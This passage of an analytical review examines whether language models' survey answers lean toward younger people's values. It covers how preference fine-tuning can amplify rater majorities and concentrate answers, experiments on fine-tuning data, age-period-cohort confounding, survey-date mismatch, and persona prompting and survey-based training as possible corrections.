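The researchers then trained the model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with. In theory, the best balance between the two is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

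where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. With β at 1, it ends up giving A 70% of the time, the same share as the raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. Real training would fall short of this limit, and they also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, which holds the model back. Still, a modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the model.

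An age difference could grow in the same way. If 60% of raters under 35 prefer answer A and 60% of older raters prefer B, a group with equal numbers of each would be evenly split. With 14 younger raters and five older ones, about 55% would prefer A, and with β at 0.02 the formula again predicts that the model would give A more than 99.9% of the time.

However, few of InstructGPT's prompts gave raters the chance to pass on their views about religion or divorce. About 8% of the prompts for training the reward model asked for opinionated content. About 1% asked for a moral judgement, as did 0.3% of the prompts with example answers. Raters had to mark any answer that expressed a moral judgement, and their instructions for the training data put helpfulness ahead of everything else. Any effect the raters had on the model's moral views was probably mostly indirect.

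### Base and fine-tuned models compared

The table compares the gaps between groups in the base and fine-tuned models that Santurkar and colleagues tested. Each number is one group's alignment score minus another's. For example, 0.025 under "Age" means that the alignment score for adults under 30 is 0.025 higher than the score for people over 65.

| Model | Age: 18–29 minus 65+ | Education: postgraduate minus less than high school | Ideology: liberal minus conservative |
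|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (base) | 0.024 | −0.039 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (fine-tuned) | 0.029 | −0.023 | 0.008 |
| ada (base) | 0.028 | −0.035 | −0.012 |
| text-ada-001 (fine-tuned) | 0.000 | −0.015 | −0.011 |
| davinci (base) | 0.025 | −0.026 | 0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 (fine-tuned) | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 (fine-tuned) | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned) | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

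Fine-tuning moves the education gap in the same direction in every family of models. Unlike davinci, text-davinci-003 matches postgraduates (0.716) better than people who didn't finish high school (0.684). The political skew mostly follows the same pattern. Davinci matches liberals and conservatives almost equally, but text-davinci-003 matches liberals best. In OpenAI's fine-tuned models, the tilt toward educated people is fairly consistent across topics. The political tilt is not, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are closer to conservatives on religion.

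The pattern for age is different. Davinci matches young people's views more closely than older people's, but this gap nearly disappears in text-davinci-003, which matches people aged 50 to 64 worst. Text-davinci-002 keeps about half of davinci's gap, and AI21's fine-tuned model has a slightly wider gap than its base model.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's fine-tuned models match best resemble InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young graduates and either Southeast Asian or White. The results for education fit this pattern well, but young raters should also have widened young people's lead, and it didn't widen. Asian Americans' lead over White Americans barely grew either, from 0.008 for davinci to 0.009 for text-davinci-003. The researchers also link the models' poor match with people over 65 to there being no raters that old, but text-davinci-003's score with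 that group is within 0.004 of its score with every other age group.

### Why the age gap may have shrunk

Davinci and text-davinci-003 differ in more than their ratings, because text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on another model, code-davinci-002. AI21's pair is closer to a before-and-after test, since j1-grande-v2-beta is a fine-tuned version of j1-grande, although Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may itself have had some fine-tuning. From j1-grande to j1-grande-v2-beta, the score fell by 0.007 in both age groups under 50 and by 0.012 in both older ones. This suggests that fine-tuning slightly increased the lean toward the young, but a difference of 0.005 in one pair of models is weak evidence.

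A second difference is that text-davinci-003 typically puts more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Answers this concentrated can remove or reverse an age gap. The table uses Pew's figures on whether viewing pornography is wrong, with "not a moral issue" in the middle as before.

| Invented model | Score with ages 18–29 | Score with ages 65+ | Lead of the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers evenly | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
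| Always "morally wrong" | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.17 |
| Always "not a moral issue" | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Always "morally acceptable" | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

"Morally wrong" is the most common answer in both age groups. A model that always gives it is closer to older people because more of them choose it. A base model with evenly spread answers could therefore go from leaning young to leaning old just by concentrating on the answer that both groups favour.

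A model with concentrated answers will be closer to older people on some questions and to younger people on others, so over hundreds of questions these differences will partly cancel out. Its scores with every age group will also fall, because no large group of people is unanimous. Both changes happened between davinci and text-davinci-003, which scores about 0.70 with all four age groups, well below davinci.

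Concentrated answers could also explain some of the education reversal. Base models may match postgraduates worst because postgraduates' answers are less evenly spread than other people's. If so, a model that settled on the most common answers would match postgraduates relatively well whatever its raters thought, and the reversal would be weaker evidence of the raters' influence.

But if this were the whole explanation, people over 65 should have gained about as much as postgraduates, since davinci's age and education gaps were nearly the same size. Instead, people over 65 only drew level with the young. Fine-tuning may have moved the content of the answers toward young people's views, with the concentration of the answers hiding the shift. Scores averaged over every question can't show whether this happened.

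A better test compares the model with each group's most common answer instead of its full spread of answers. Santurkar and colleagues did this on contentious topics and found that text-davinci-003 came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, for instance, which no real group of liberals would. They report the test for political groups but not age groups.

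### Newer open models

Current models show the same narrowing of answers. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which used models as judges, average entropy was 0.919 for base models and 0.274 for fine-tuned ones.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of three open models, Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B, on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. The models replied in free text, either with no identity or as a member of one of six groups. Another model then sorted the replies into Pew's answer options, which kept any preference for the option labelled "A" from affecting the results. On a scale equivalent to the alignment score, the base models averaged 0.85 to 0.86 and the fine-tuned ones 0.77 to 0.81. An even spread over the options would have scored 0.81. The fine-tuned models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar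 to one another in wording as the base models' replies were, even with the randomness of their word choice turned up.

The study doesn't test age, because its six groups were defined by party, ideology, income and religion. But it shows that measuring the age gap in these three pairs would have the same problem as comparing davinci with text-davinci-003, since it would mean comparing varied answers with concentrated ones.

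There are some results by age for fine-tuned models from 2024 and 2025, but for a different task. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), five models stated a percentage for each answer option in Pew's questions instead of choosing one option. The table gives a score out of 100 for how well these percentages matched each age group's answers.

| Model | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
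|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89.7 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 87.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| Mistral Large | 86.9 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68.9 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 62.1 |

All five models in the table match adults under 30 better than people over 65, by 0.2 to 6.8 points. The gap is widest in the least accurate model and almost absent in the most accurate one. These percentages reflect what a model has learned about public opinion, so they are poor evidence about its default answers. They do suggest that fine-tuning alone doesn't determine the size of an age gap, since all five models were fine-tuned and their gaps still differ.

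### Experiments that control the training data

Researchers can isolate the effect of fine-tuning by starting from one base model and changing only the fine-tuning data. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, saving copies at intervals during training. They asked the copies 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was supportive, opposed or neutral.

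Training on example answers changed the models' positions most, and quickly. Training on WildChat, a set of real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The models copied the most common stance in the examples, which was neutral in WildChat (about 72% of relevant answers) and supportive in Alpaca (67%).

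Training on preferred and rejected answers usually did much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried two popular datasets in which both answers in a pair tended to take the same position and differ in style or length. They call the changes minimal, although one training method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, another method, direct preference optimisation, raised support for immigration by 53 points.

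The study measured models' positions on topics and didn't compare them with those of any group of people, so it provides no direct evidence about age. But if commercial models learn in the same way, the people who write example answers influence a model's values more than the people who rank answers. A survey of raters that combines the two groups would then be a poor guide to whose values a model has learned.

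Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested what happens when one group supplies more of the examples. They took Pew questions on which two groups' majority answers differ, such as those of Democrats and Republicans. For each pair of groups they made 11 training sets, in which the first group's answers filled 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They then calculated

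agreement with group 1 = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. A model that copied its training set exactly would score 0.7 when 70% of the examples came from group 1. The three base models went further than that. On questions that the training had covered in other words, their answers were more lopsided than the examples, whichever of five training methods the researchers used. On questions that it hadn't covered, the answers shifted in the same direction but by less. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

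An existing lean could also survive later training. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a one-sided model became roughly balanced after a second round of training on balanced example answers, but stayed close to its original lean when they used balanced pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead.

The experiment tested party, education and religion, but not age. Age would be awkward to study this way because young and old people often have the same most common answer, as they do on pornography. The experiment makes it plausible that a team of mostly young raters could have an outsized effect, but only on questions where younger and older raters would choose differently.

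### Whether older raters judge answers differently

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. The researchers estimated the effect of age, holding country, gender, politics and ethnicity constant.

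Age had a significant effect on only one of the five ratings. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. In this kind of regression, this figure normally refers to the odds of giving a higher rating. If a younger person had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was helpful, someone in their fifties would have about a 37% chance.

This difference might not affect a model that learns from rankings. If older raters mark every answer down by the same amount, they still rank the answers in the same order, and the reward model's formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Older raters would change the training signal only if they preferred different answers, and average ratings don't show whether they do.

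Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's. The researchers didn't make the same comparison for age, because age had no consistent effect on emotional awareness or toxicity.

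That is limited evidence against the idea that young raters explain a lean toward younger people's values. Older adults were underrepresented in the study, and toxicity and helpfulness are not the subjects on which Pew finds that young and old differ. A 70-year-old and a 25-year-old might agree that an answer about divorce is polite but disagree about whether it is right.

Even when a company hires some older raters, the way it combines ratings can erase their views. Ali and colleagues found that raters disagreed about the same answer in 85% of cases. If three people rate each answer, the company keeps the majority view, and one rater in five is over 65, then people over 65 will form the majority for only about one answer in ten. In Ali and colleagues' study, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority voting.

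### Feedback from models instead of people

Raters' ages matter less when a model does the rating. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers against a list of written principles. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass disagreement between people and may enforce a narrow set of values. The ages of the people who write the principles could matter too, and the model's own training affects how it interprets them.

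Much fine-tuning data also comes from models. Bhatia and colleagues note that widely used sets of preferred and rejected answers are often machine-written and scored by a ready-made reward model. The reward models that Elle tested ranked age groups in much the same order, so developers who rely on them could end up with models that have similar age patterns, even if the developers share no raters.

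Human raters still have some influence in such cases, because people helped train the models that now write and score the data. WildChat's neutral answers, for example, came from GPT-3.5, which people had helped fine-tune. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether models pick up leanings this way by training small "student" models on the output of "teacher" models whose leanings they had set. The students picked up those leanings even when the training material contained no explicit questions about opinions. A company could therefore recruit raters of every age and still produce a model that picks up a lean from the one that wrote its training examples.

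## Whether a model's position belongs to an age, a generation or a date

Suppose a model's answers match those of people aged 25 to 34. Those people's views may come from their stage of life (an age effect), when they were born (a cohort effect) or the year of the survey (a period effect). Research on models' lean toward younger people's views tends not to separate these effects. *The Generation Gap*, by Liu and colleagues, calls its age groups "cohorts", while Wightman and colleagues sort people into generations. Each study used a single survey wave, in which an age group and a generation are almost the same people, so neither can show that a model has a generation's values.

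### The same model twenty years later

A model that nobody retrains will give the same spread of answers in 2040 as it did in 2020, but people's answers may change. Suppose the model matches people who were 25 to 34 in 2020, born between 1986 and 1995. If their views are a cohort effect, they will still hold them in 2040, and the model will resemble people aged 45 to 54. If their views are an age effect, those views will change as they get older, and the model will resemble the new 25-to-34-year-olds, born between 2006 and 2015. If a period effect has changed views at all ages, the model may not resemble any group.

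The table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of people who call some behaviour wrong. The model calls it wrong 40% of the time throughout.

| | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65–74 | Closest to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 25–34 |
| 2040, age effect only | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 25–34 |
| 2040, cohort effect only | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 45–54 |
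| 2040, age effect and a 30-point fall at all ages | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 65–74, but 10 points away |

The cohort row is based on the assumption that each new generation continues the trend. In the last row, a researcher would report that the model leans old, although it gives the same answers that made it look young in 2020.

Some models may not have matched any group. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the 2017–2022 World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten basic values. The two countries furthest apart differed by 0.484 on the paper's measure of distance, and most models were further than that from their closest country. The paper didn't compare age groups, but a model that far from every country probably doesn't have the values of any generation.

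### Why the effects can't be separated without an assumption

Waiting until 2040 would show whom the model resembles, but not necessarily why. Suppose that age, survey year and birth year each change people's answers at a steady rate:

share who call it wrong = constant + a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

Birth year is survey year minus age, so age − survey year + birth year is always zero. A researcher can therefore add any number to both a and c, and subtract the same number from p, without changing the share the formula predicts for any group in any year.

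Two different explanations fit the cohort row. In the first, people never change their minds, and those born each year are half a point more lenient than those born the year before (a = 0, p = 0, c = −0.5). In the second, people become stricter by half a point a year as they age, while the whole country becomes more lenient by half a point a year (a = 0.5, p = −0.5, c = 0). Both produce 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% in 2040. More surveys wouldn't show which explanation is right, because every later wave would fit both.

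This problem affects only steady trends. If people of every age become more lenient in one year and then change back, the surveys can show it without an extra assumption. They can also show a bend in a trend, such as the flattening after about age 40 that Vilar found for tradition and security.

To separate the steady trends, survey researchers have to add information or an assumption from outside the data. They commonly assume that one effect is zero. For example, researchers who think that values settle by early adulthood can ignore later age effects and attribute the remaining differences to cohort and period. But Smallenbroek and colleagues found that Germans' values kept changing in adulthood, so this assumption is at best an approximation. Following the same people for years, as they did, doesn't solve the problem by itself, because everyone in the study gets a year older with each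 calendar year.

Some researchers group birth years into wide bands and assume that everyone in a band has the same cohort effect. This makes the calculation possible, but the answer can depend on where the bands begin and end. A related method treats cohort and period effects as random departures from an average, which is also an assumption about their trends. Researchers can also replace birth year with something they think explains the cohort effect, such as a country's prosperity while a generation was growing up. This works only if prosperity accounts for the whole effect.

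A more cautious approach is to set limits on the size of an effect. For the surveys in the cohort row, a − c = 0.5, the difference per year of age within a survey, and p + c = −0.5, the yearly change among people of a given age. If a researcher assumes that ageing makes people stricter by between 0 and 0.2 points a year, then c must be between −0.5 and −0.3, and p between −0.2 and 0. Most of the difference between old and young would then be a cohort effect, but that conclusion depends on the assumed limits.

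Values may not always change smoothly. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites research showing that several former Soviet states moved toward traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from one generation to the next would have missed this shift.

### When the survey is older than the model

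A model can also look young because the survey is out of date. The World Values Survey answers date from 2017 to 2022, and many models were trained on later text. In the invented example, the average across the five age groups in 2020 is 50%. Suppose the share falls by 10 points at every age by 2026. A model that exactly matched the public in 2026 would then answer 40%. It would be closest to people aged 25 to 34 in the 2020 survey, but to people aged 45 to 54 in a 2026 survey.

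This requires public opinion to have moved toward views that were once more common among the young. If it moved the other way, an up-to-date model's answers would resemble those of older people. For example, young Americans judge divorce more strictly than their elders, so the whole country would have to have become stricter about it.

Opinion can change fast enough for the date to matter. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compares old and recent answers to 408 questions in 72 countries. The share of French respondents who agreed that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020. About three quarters of the 10,360 comparisons show a change of more than 0.03 on the alignment score's scale, and 0.03 is roughly the difference that chance variation between samples would produce. Davinci's whole age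 gap is smaller, at 0.025, but it is an average over many questions, on which changes in opinion would partly cancel out, and many of the *ChronoCulture* comparisons cover a decade or more.

The date mismatch can't explain the lean in davinci itself. OpenAI released that model in 2020, and Santurkar and colleagues used answers that Pew collected between 2017 and 2021, so the model's training text was no newer than many of the answers. The mismatch is a better explanation for the models that Liu and colleagues tested, since some of those came out in 2023. It would also fit the lack of a shared young lean in Europe, where Wightman and colleagues used answers from 2023 and 2024, though the studies also differ in other ways.

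### Which survey period models match

The mismatch can produce a young lean only if models reflect recent opinion. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested this in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), using 75 questions that appear in three waves of the World Values Survey (2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). They asked models to give a percentage for each answer option and compared the results with each wave using the alignment score. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best. The researchers suggest this is because the people who rate models' answers have present-day views, or because social media has made recent opinions easier to find in training data.

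Two other possible explanations weaken this finding. Liu, Kaneko and Chu included only countries that the models already matched fairly well in the latest wave, six for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Some of these countries may have qualified because their latest answers happened to be close to the model's, which would give that wave an advantage. People's answers may also have become more evenly spread over time, in which case a model that hedges would match the latest wave best whatever it had learned about recent opinion.

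Daryani and colleagues studied 40 countries without selecting those that the models matched well. They reduced ten indicators from the World Values Survey to two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. They then asked four models to describe each country without naming a year. On average across the 36 countries whose values had clearly changed, every model's descriptions were closest to the newest survey, but the results for individual countries were less clear.

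| Model | Countries where the newest survey was closest | Average lag in years | Average lag in survey waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | about 57% | 4.7 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 57% | 4.5 | 0.67 |

The lag is the time between the newest survey and the one closest to the model's description. At face value, these models describe opinion as it was several years before the last survey, which is the opposite of what the mismatch explanation requires. But the lag can't be negative, so a model that described 2026 perfectly would score zero at best, and any error could only increase its lag. Since each country has three or four surveys, choosing one at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves. Claude's lag isn't much shorter than that, so its descriptions may have little connection to any particular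 date.

The models' errors are also mixed in direction. Almost all the countries had been moving toward secular and self-expression values. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries further toward self-expression than the latest survey did, as expected if the models reflected more recent opinion. But Claude, GPT and Gemini placed countries too far toward traditional values, against the trend.

Saha and colleagues found a similarly weak connection to the present. When the prompt named no year, six models' descriptions were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, the newest survey was closest 55% of the time where there were two surveys, compared with 50% for a year chosen at random, and 36% of the time where there were more, compared with 31%. Naming a recent year in the prompt hardly improved the match, so researchers can't fix the date mismatch just by telling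 a model to answer as people would have in 2018.

All three studies asked models to describe other people, and a model's default answers could be more up to date than its descriptions of a country. None of the studies sorted people by age. The date mismatch remains possible, but the studies don't show that models follow recent opinion closely enough for the mismatch to explain much of the lean.

### Successive versions of one model

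If the mismatch were the cause, each new version of a model should look younger than the last when compared with the same earlier survey. No published study appears to have tested this by age, but Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 with 2017–2022 survey answers from ten countries, without an age breakdown. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in all ten, and GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in every country except Vietnam. In Germany, the scores were 0.799, 0.847 and 0.883.

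If newer models had kept up with changes in public opinion, each might have matched this ageing survey less well than the last. Scores rose instead, but this doesn't rule out a shift towards more recent opinion, because newer models may also be better at estimating how people answer surveys, which could hide the shift.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the same three of Schwartz's values (stimulation, self-direction and hedonism) stand out for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released about two years apart. This profile might look young in a comparison by age, because younger people tend to care more about excitement. Its persistence suggests that it comes more from something OpenAI's models share, such as how the company trains them, than from the date of their training text, but two models are too few to establish this.

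### Models trained only on old text

A more direct way to study the effect of date is to train a model only on text published up to a particular year. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes several such models, including TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its developers avoided using modern AI systems to convert scanned pages to text, because those systems can insert present-day facts. Telling an ordinary model to answer as if it were 1930 is less reliable, because its training data covers later events that may still affect its answers.

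Talkie could show how the date of a model's training text can be mistaken for a generation's influence. If researchers gave it a present-day survey and its answers came closest to those of people over 75, they might say that it had an older generation's values. But those people were born after 1930 or were small children at the time, so they wrote none of its training text. They would only be the living adults whose formative years were nearest to the date of that text. Similarly, a model trained on very recent text could be closest to people in their twenties even if people of all ages had written that text.

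Historical models have not yet provided such evidence. Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study people, not to measure its values. They had 240 participants predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or GPT-5.5, and those who predicted Talkie's became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. The researchers warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of its period believed. One reason, given in *Chronologic* (2026), is that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, so a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. There is also no World Values Survey from the 1920s to check Talkie against.

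A comparison between Talkie and GPT-5.5 wouldn't isolate the effect of date, because the two also differ in size, training and ability. Researchers would need a series of models that were alike except that their training text ended in, say, 2000, 2010 and 2020, all dates for which surveys exist. If the date of the text matters, the 2020 model's answers should match those of younger respondents than the 2000 model's answers do when both are compared with the same survey wave. But Underwood (2025) argues in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that training an advanced model from scratch for every period could take an impractical amount of computing and labour.

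### Following birth cohorts with a fixed model

To settle whether a model resembles a birth cohort or an age group, researchers could save its default answers once and compare them with several waves of a survey. They would calculate the model's alignment score with each cohort and each age group in every wave. The model resembles a cohort if its answers stay closest to those of people born between 1986 and 1995 as they grow older, and an age group if they stay closest to those of whoever is 25 to 34 at the time of each wave.

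Researchers could begin with existing surveys. In a survey from 2010, a model that follows the cohort born in 1986–1995 should be closest to adults under 25, while one that follows an age group should still be closest to people aged 25 to 34. The 75 questions that Liu, Kaneko and Chu used would allow this comparison for three waves of the World Values Survey, but adding the preceding wave would leave only 48 in common. The next wave will extend the comparison, but as Saha and colleagues note, it has not yet been released.

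Other surveys have the same shortage of repeated questions. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim, 2023) reports that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, has asked most of its questions only once or twice. Kim used a language model to help predict the missing answers and recover trends such as growing support for same-sex marriage. Those predictions would be a poor substitute for real answers in this test, because any errors the two language models share could make the model under study seem closer to people than it is.

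The test would also need two imaginary models for comparison, one that spreads its answers evenly and one that always picks the midpoint. If these moved from one cohort to another in the same way as the real model, the movement would reflect changes in how varied or moderate people's answers were. Running several versions of a model on every survey wave would help identify a date mismatch. Such a mismatch should make newer versions look younger against an old survey but not against one from their own time.

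Even a clear result would not show what causes people's views. If a model kept matching the 1986–1995 cohort, the reason could be a true cohort effect, or an age effect and a period effect that cancel out, as in the invented example. Either way, a company could use the result to predict which users an unchanged model will match in ten years, provided the trend continues.

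## Whether the skew can be corrected, and toward whom

### Prompts that state an age

The easiest way to try to correct a model that leans young is an identity prompt telling it to answer as someone older. Liu and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT by adding a sentence that asked it to suppose it came from a particular country and age group. They then measured how far its answers were from those of Americans that age. The answers came no closer in eight of the 13 question categories. The eight appear to include ethical values, where all six models in the study had steep slopes.

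The prompt did work on a question about how often people get their news from the radio. ChatGPT reported more radio listening when it answered as an older person, which matches what older Americans say. But that habit is easy to guess from someone's age, unlike opinions about divorce or abortion. Liu and colleagues think more elaborate prompts might do better, but they had no time or budget to try them.

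Santurkar and colleagues had tried a more generous test on 500 contentious Pew questions. They described the target group to the model in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description and as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they counted whichever description worked best. That choice requires knowing the group's real answers, so the results overstate how well the method works. Most models still improved only modestly, and by about the same amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst were still matched worst. The 22 target groups included Republicans and Jewish Americans but no age groups.

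Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) tested age directly on newer models in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* Loneliness is an experience and not a value, but it makes a good test because the real age difference is the opposite of the stereotype. The researchers used a 2022 survey of 1,720 people in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden who were either 18 to 34 or at least 65. Three questions about companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated give each person a score from 3 to 9. Younger adults were lonelier in all four countries, by between 0.89 points in Italy and 1.30 in Sweden.

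Three models answered the same questions in the role of a person from a stated country and age group, 50 times for each of three wordings of the introduction. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to estimate how a whole group's scores were distributed. The table shows the results for France, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Average loneliness in France | Ages 18–34 | Ages 65+ | Older minus younger |
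|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| Mistral Small 4, answering as a person | 5.09 | 6.02 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, answering as a person | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, answering as a person | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimating the group's scores | 4.77 | 4.70 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating the group's scores | 4.95 | 3.99 | −0.95 |
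| DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimating the group's scores | 4.48 | 4.11 | −0.37 |

When answering as a person, Mistral portrayed older people as lonelier than younger adults in France, Italy and Poland, and Terra did in Italy and Poland. Both models' loneliness scores were within about half a point of the real average for younger adults, but were too high for older people in every country, by up to 2 points. The errors fit the stereotype that older people are lonely, although Li and colleagues caution that their study design can't show that a stereotype caused them.

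Stating an age can therefore make a model's answers worse. If a model ignored age and gave everybody the same answer, somewhere between the two groups' real averages, its error averaged over the two groups would be half the real gap. Models given an age had a smaller error than this in only one of 12 combinations of model and country, but in 11 when they estimated the group's scores instead.

Terra answered poorly as an older person even though its estimates for France were almost exactly right, so the identity prompt failed to bring out information the model had about older people. The prompt's effect was also unstable. In Sweden, Terra's gap ranged from −1.70 to 0.90 across three nearly identical introductions to the prompt.

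### Accurate averages and inaccurate gaps

A model can be accurate about people in general and wrong about how age groups differ. If a survey has equal numbers of older and younger people, then

error in the overall average = (error for older people + error for younger people) ÷ 2

error in the age gap = error for older people − error for younger people

When a model's estimates are too low for one age group and too high for another, the errors cancel in the overall average but add up in the gap between the groups. Mistral's estimates of loneliness in Poland were 0.52 too low for younger adults and 0.45 too high for older ones. Its overall average was off by less than 0.04, but its age gap was only −0.14, compared with −1.10 in the survey.

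Errors in the same direction can leave the gap between age groups accurate while making both averages wrong. DeepSeek's answers for France matched the gap very closely but made both age groups about 0.7 points less lonely than they were. That result is less certain than the others because, with one wording, DeepSeek gave only 41 to 44 usable replies out of 50 for older people in each country, and several of the malformed replies that the researchers discarded contained low scores. Li and colleagues recommend that studies report both the groups' averages and the difference between them.

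Even a model that gets both right may make the members of a group too alike. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six models the profiles of 93,901 respondents to the World Values Survey and had them predict each person's life satisfaction. All six correctly predicted higher average satisfaction for people with higher incomes. But the average standard deviation within income groups was 2.17 points in the respondents' answers, while in the models' predictions it ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

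Even a good forecaster would produce part of this narrowing. If people's profiles explain 16% of the variance in their satisfaction, the most accurate predictions have a standard deviation 40% as large as the real one, since the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. GPT-5.6 Luna's figure is also 40%. Narrow predictions therefore don't prove that a model misunderstands a group, but they become misleading when a researcher treats them as answers from simulated respondents, because real people's answers vary much more.

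Powdthavee also found that the models largely preserved the pattern of variation across income groups. People with the lowest incomes differ most in how satisfied they are, with a standard deviation about 45% above the average for all income groups. In Claude Sonnet 5's answers, the lowest-income group's standard deviation was 58% above the model's average, which was much lower than the average for real people. If models narrow every age group's answers in the same proportion, researchers could restore the variety by stretching them all equally, but this would still leave older people looking too uniform if models narrow their answers more. The income results don't show which is true for age.

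In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) treat this uniformity as a harm to the people being imitated. For age, flattening would mean that a model asked for an older person's view gives the same traditional opinions each time, even though about a quarter of Americans over 65 say that viewing pornography is not a moral issue.

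### Training on survey answers

Developers can also train a model on different groups' poll answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, argue that surveys suit this purpose because they explicitly link opinions to groups, which ordinary training text rarely does. They built SubPOP, a collection of poll results 6.5 times as large as earlier ones, and trained models to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. This cut the Wasserstein distance between the models' predictions and people's answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. For a model with an alignment score of 0.85, the same cut would raise the score to between 0.90 and 0.92.

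Such an average could hide a smaller gain for older people. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, looked at how evenly the gains are spread across groups. They used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 questions from the World Values Survey and sorted respondents into 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion and pairs of these traits. The task was to name each group's most common answer. For instance, when asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor is essential to democracy, people over 65 most often answered 10 out of 10, while those aged 25 to 34 most often answered 5.

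When Tan and colleagues tested how accurately language models imitate Singaporeans, GPT-4.1 gave the right answer 57.4% of the time. Across the study, the models imitated young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans more accurately than other groups. The researchers then trained small open models on the answers of 50 groups, such as women over 65, and tested them on 48 combinations left out of the training, such as older Buddhists. Accuracy on these combinations rose by an average of 17.4%.

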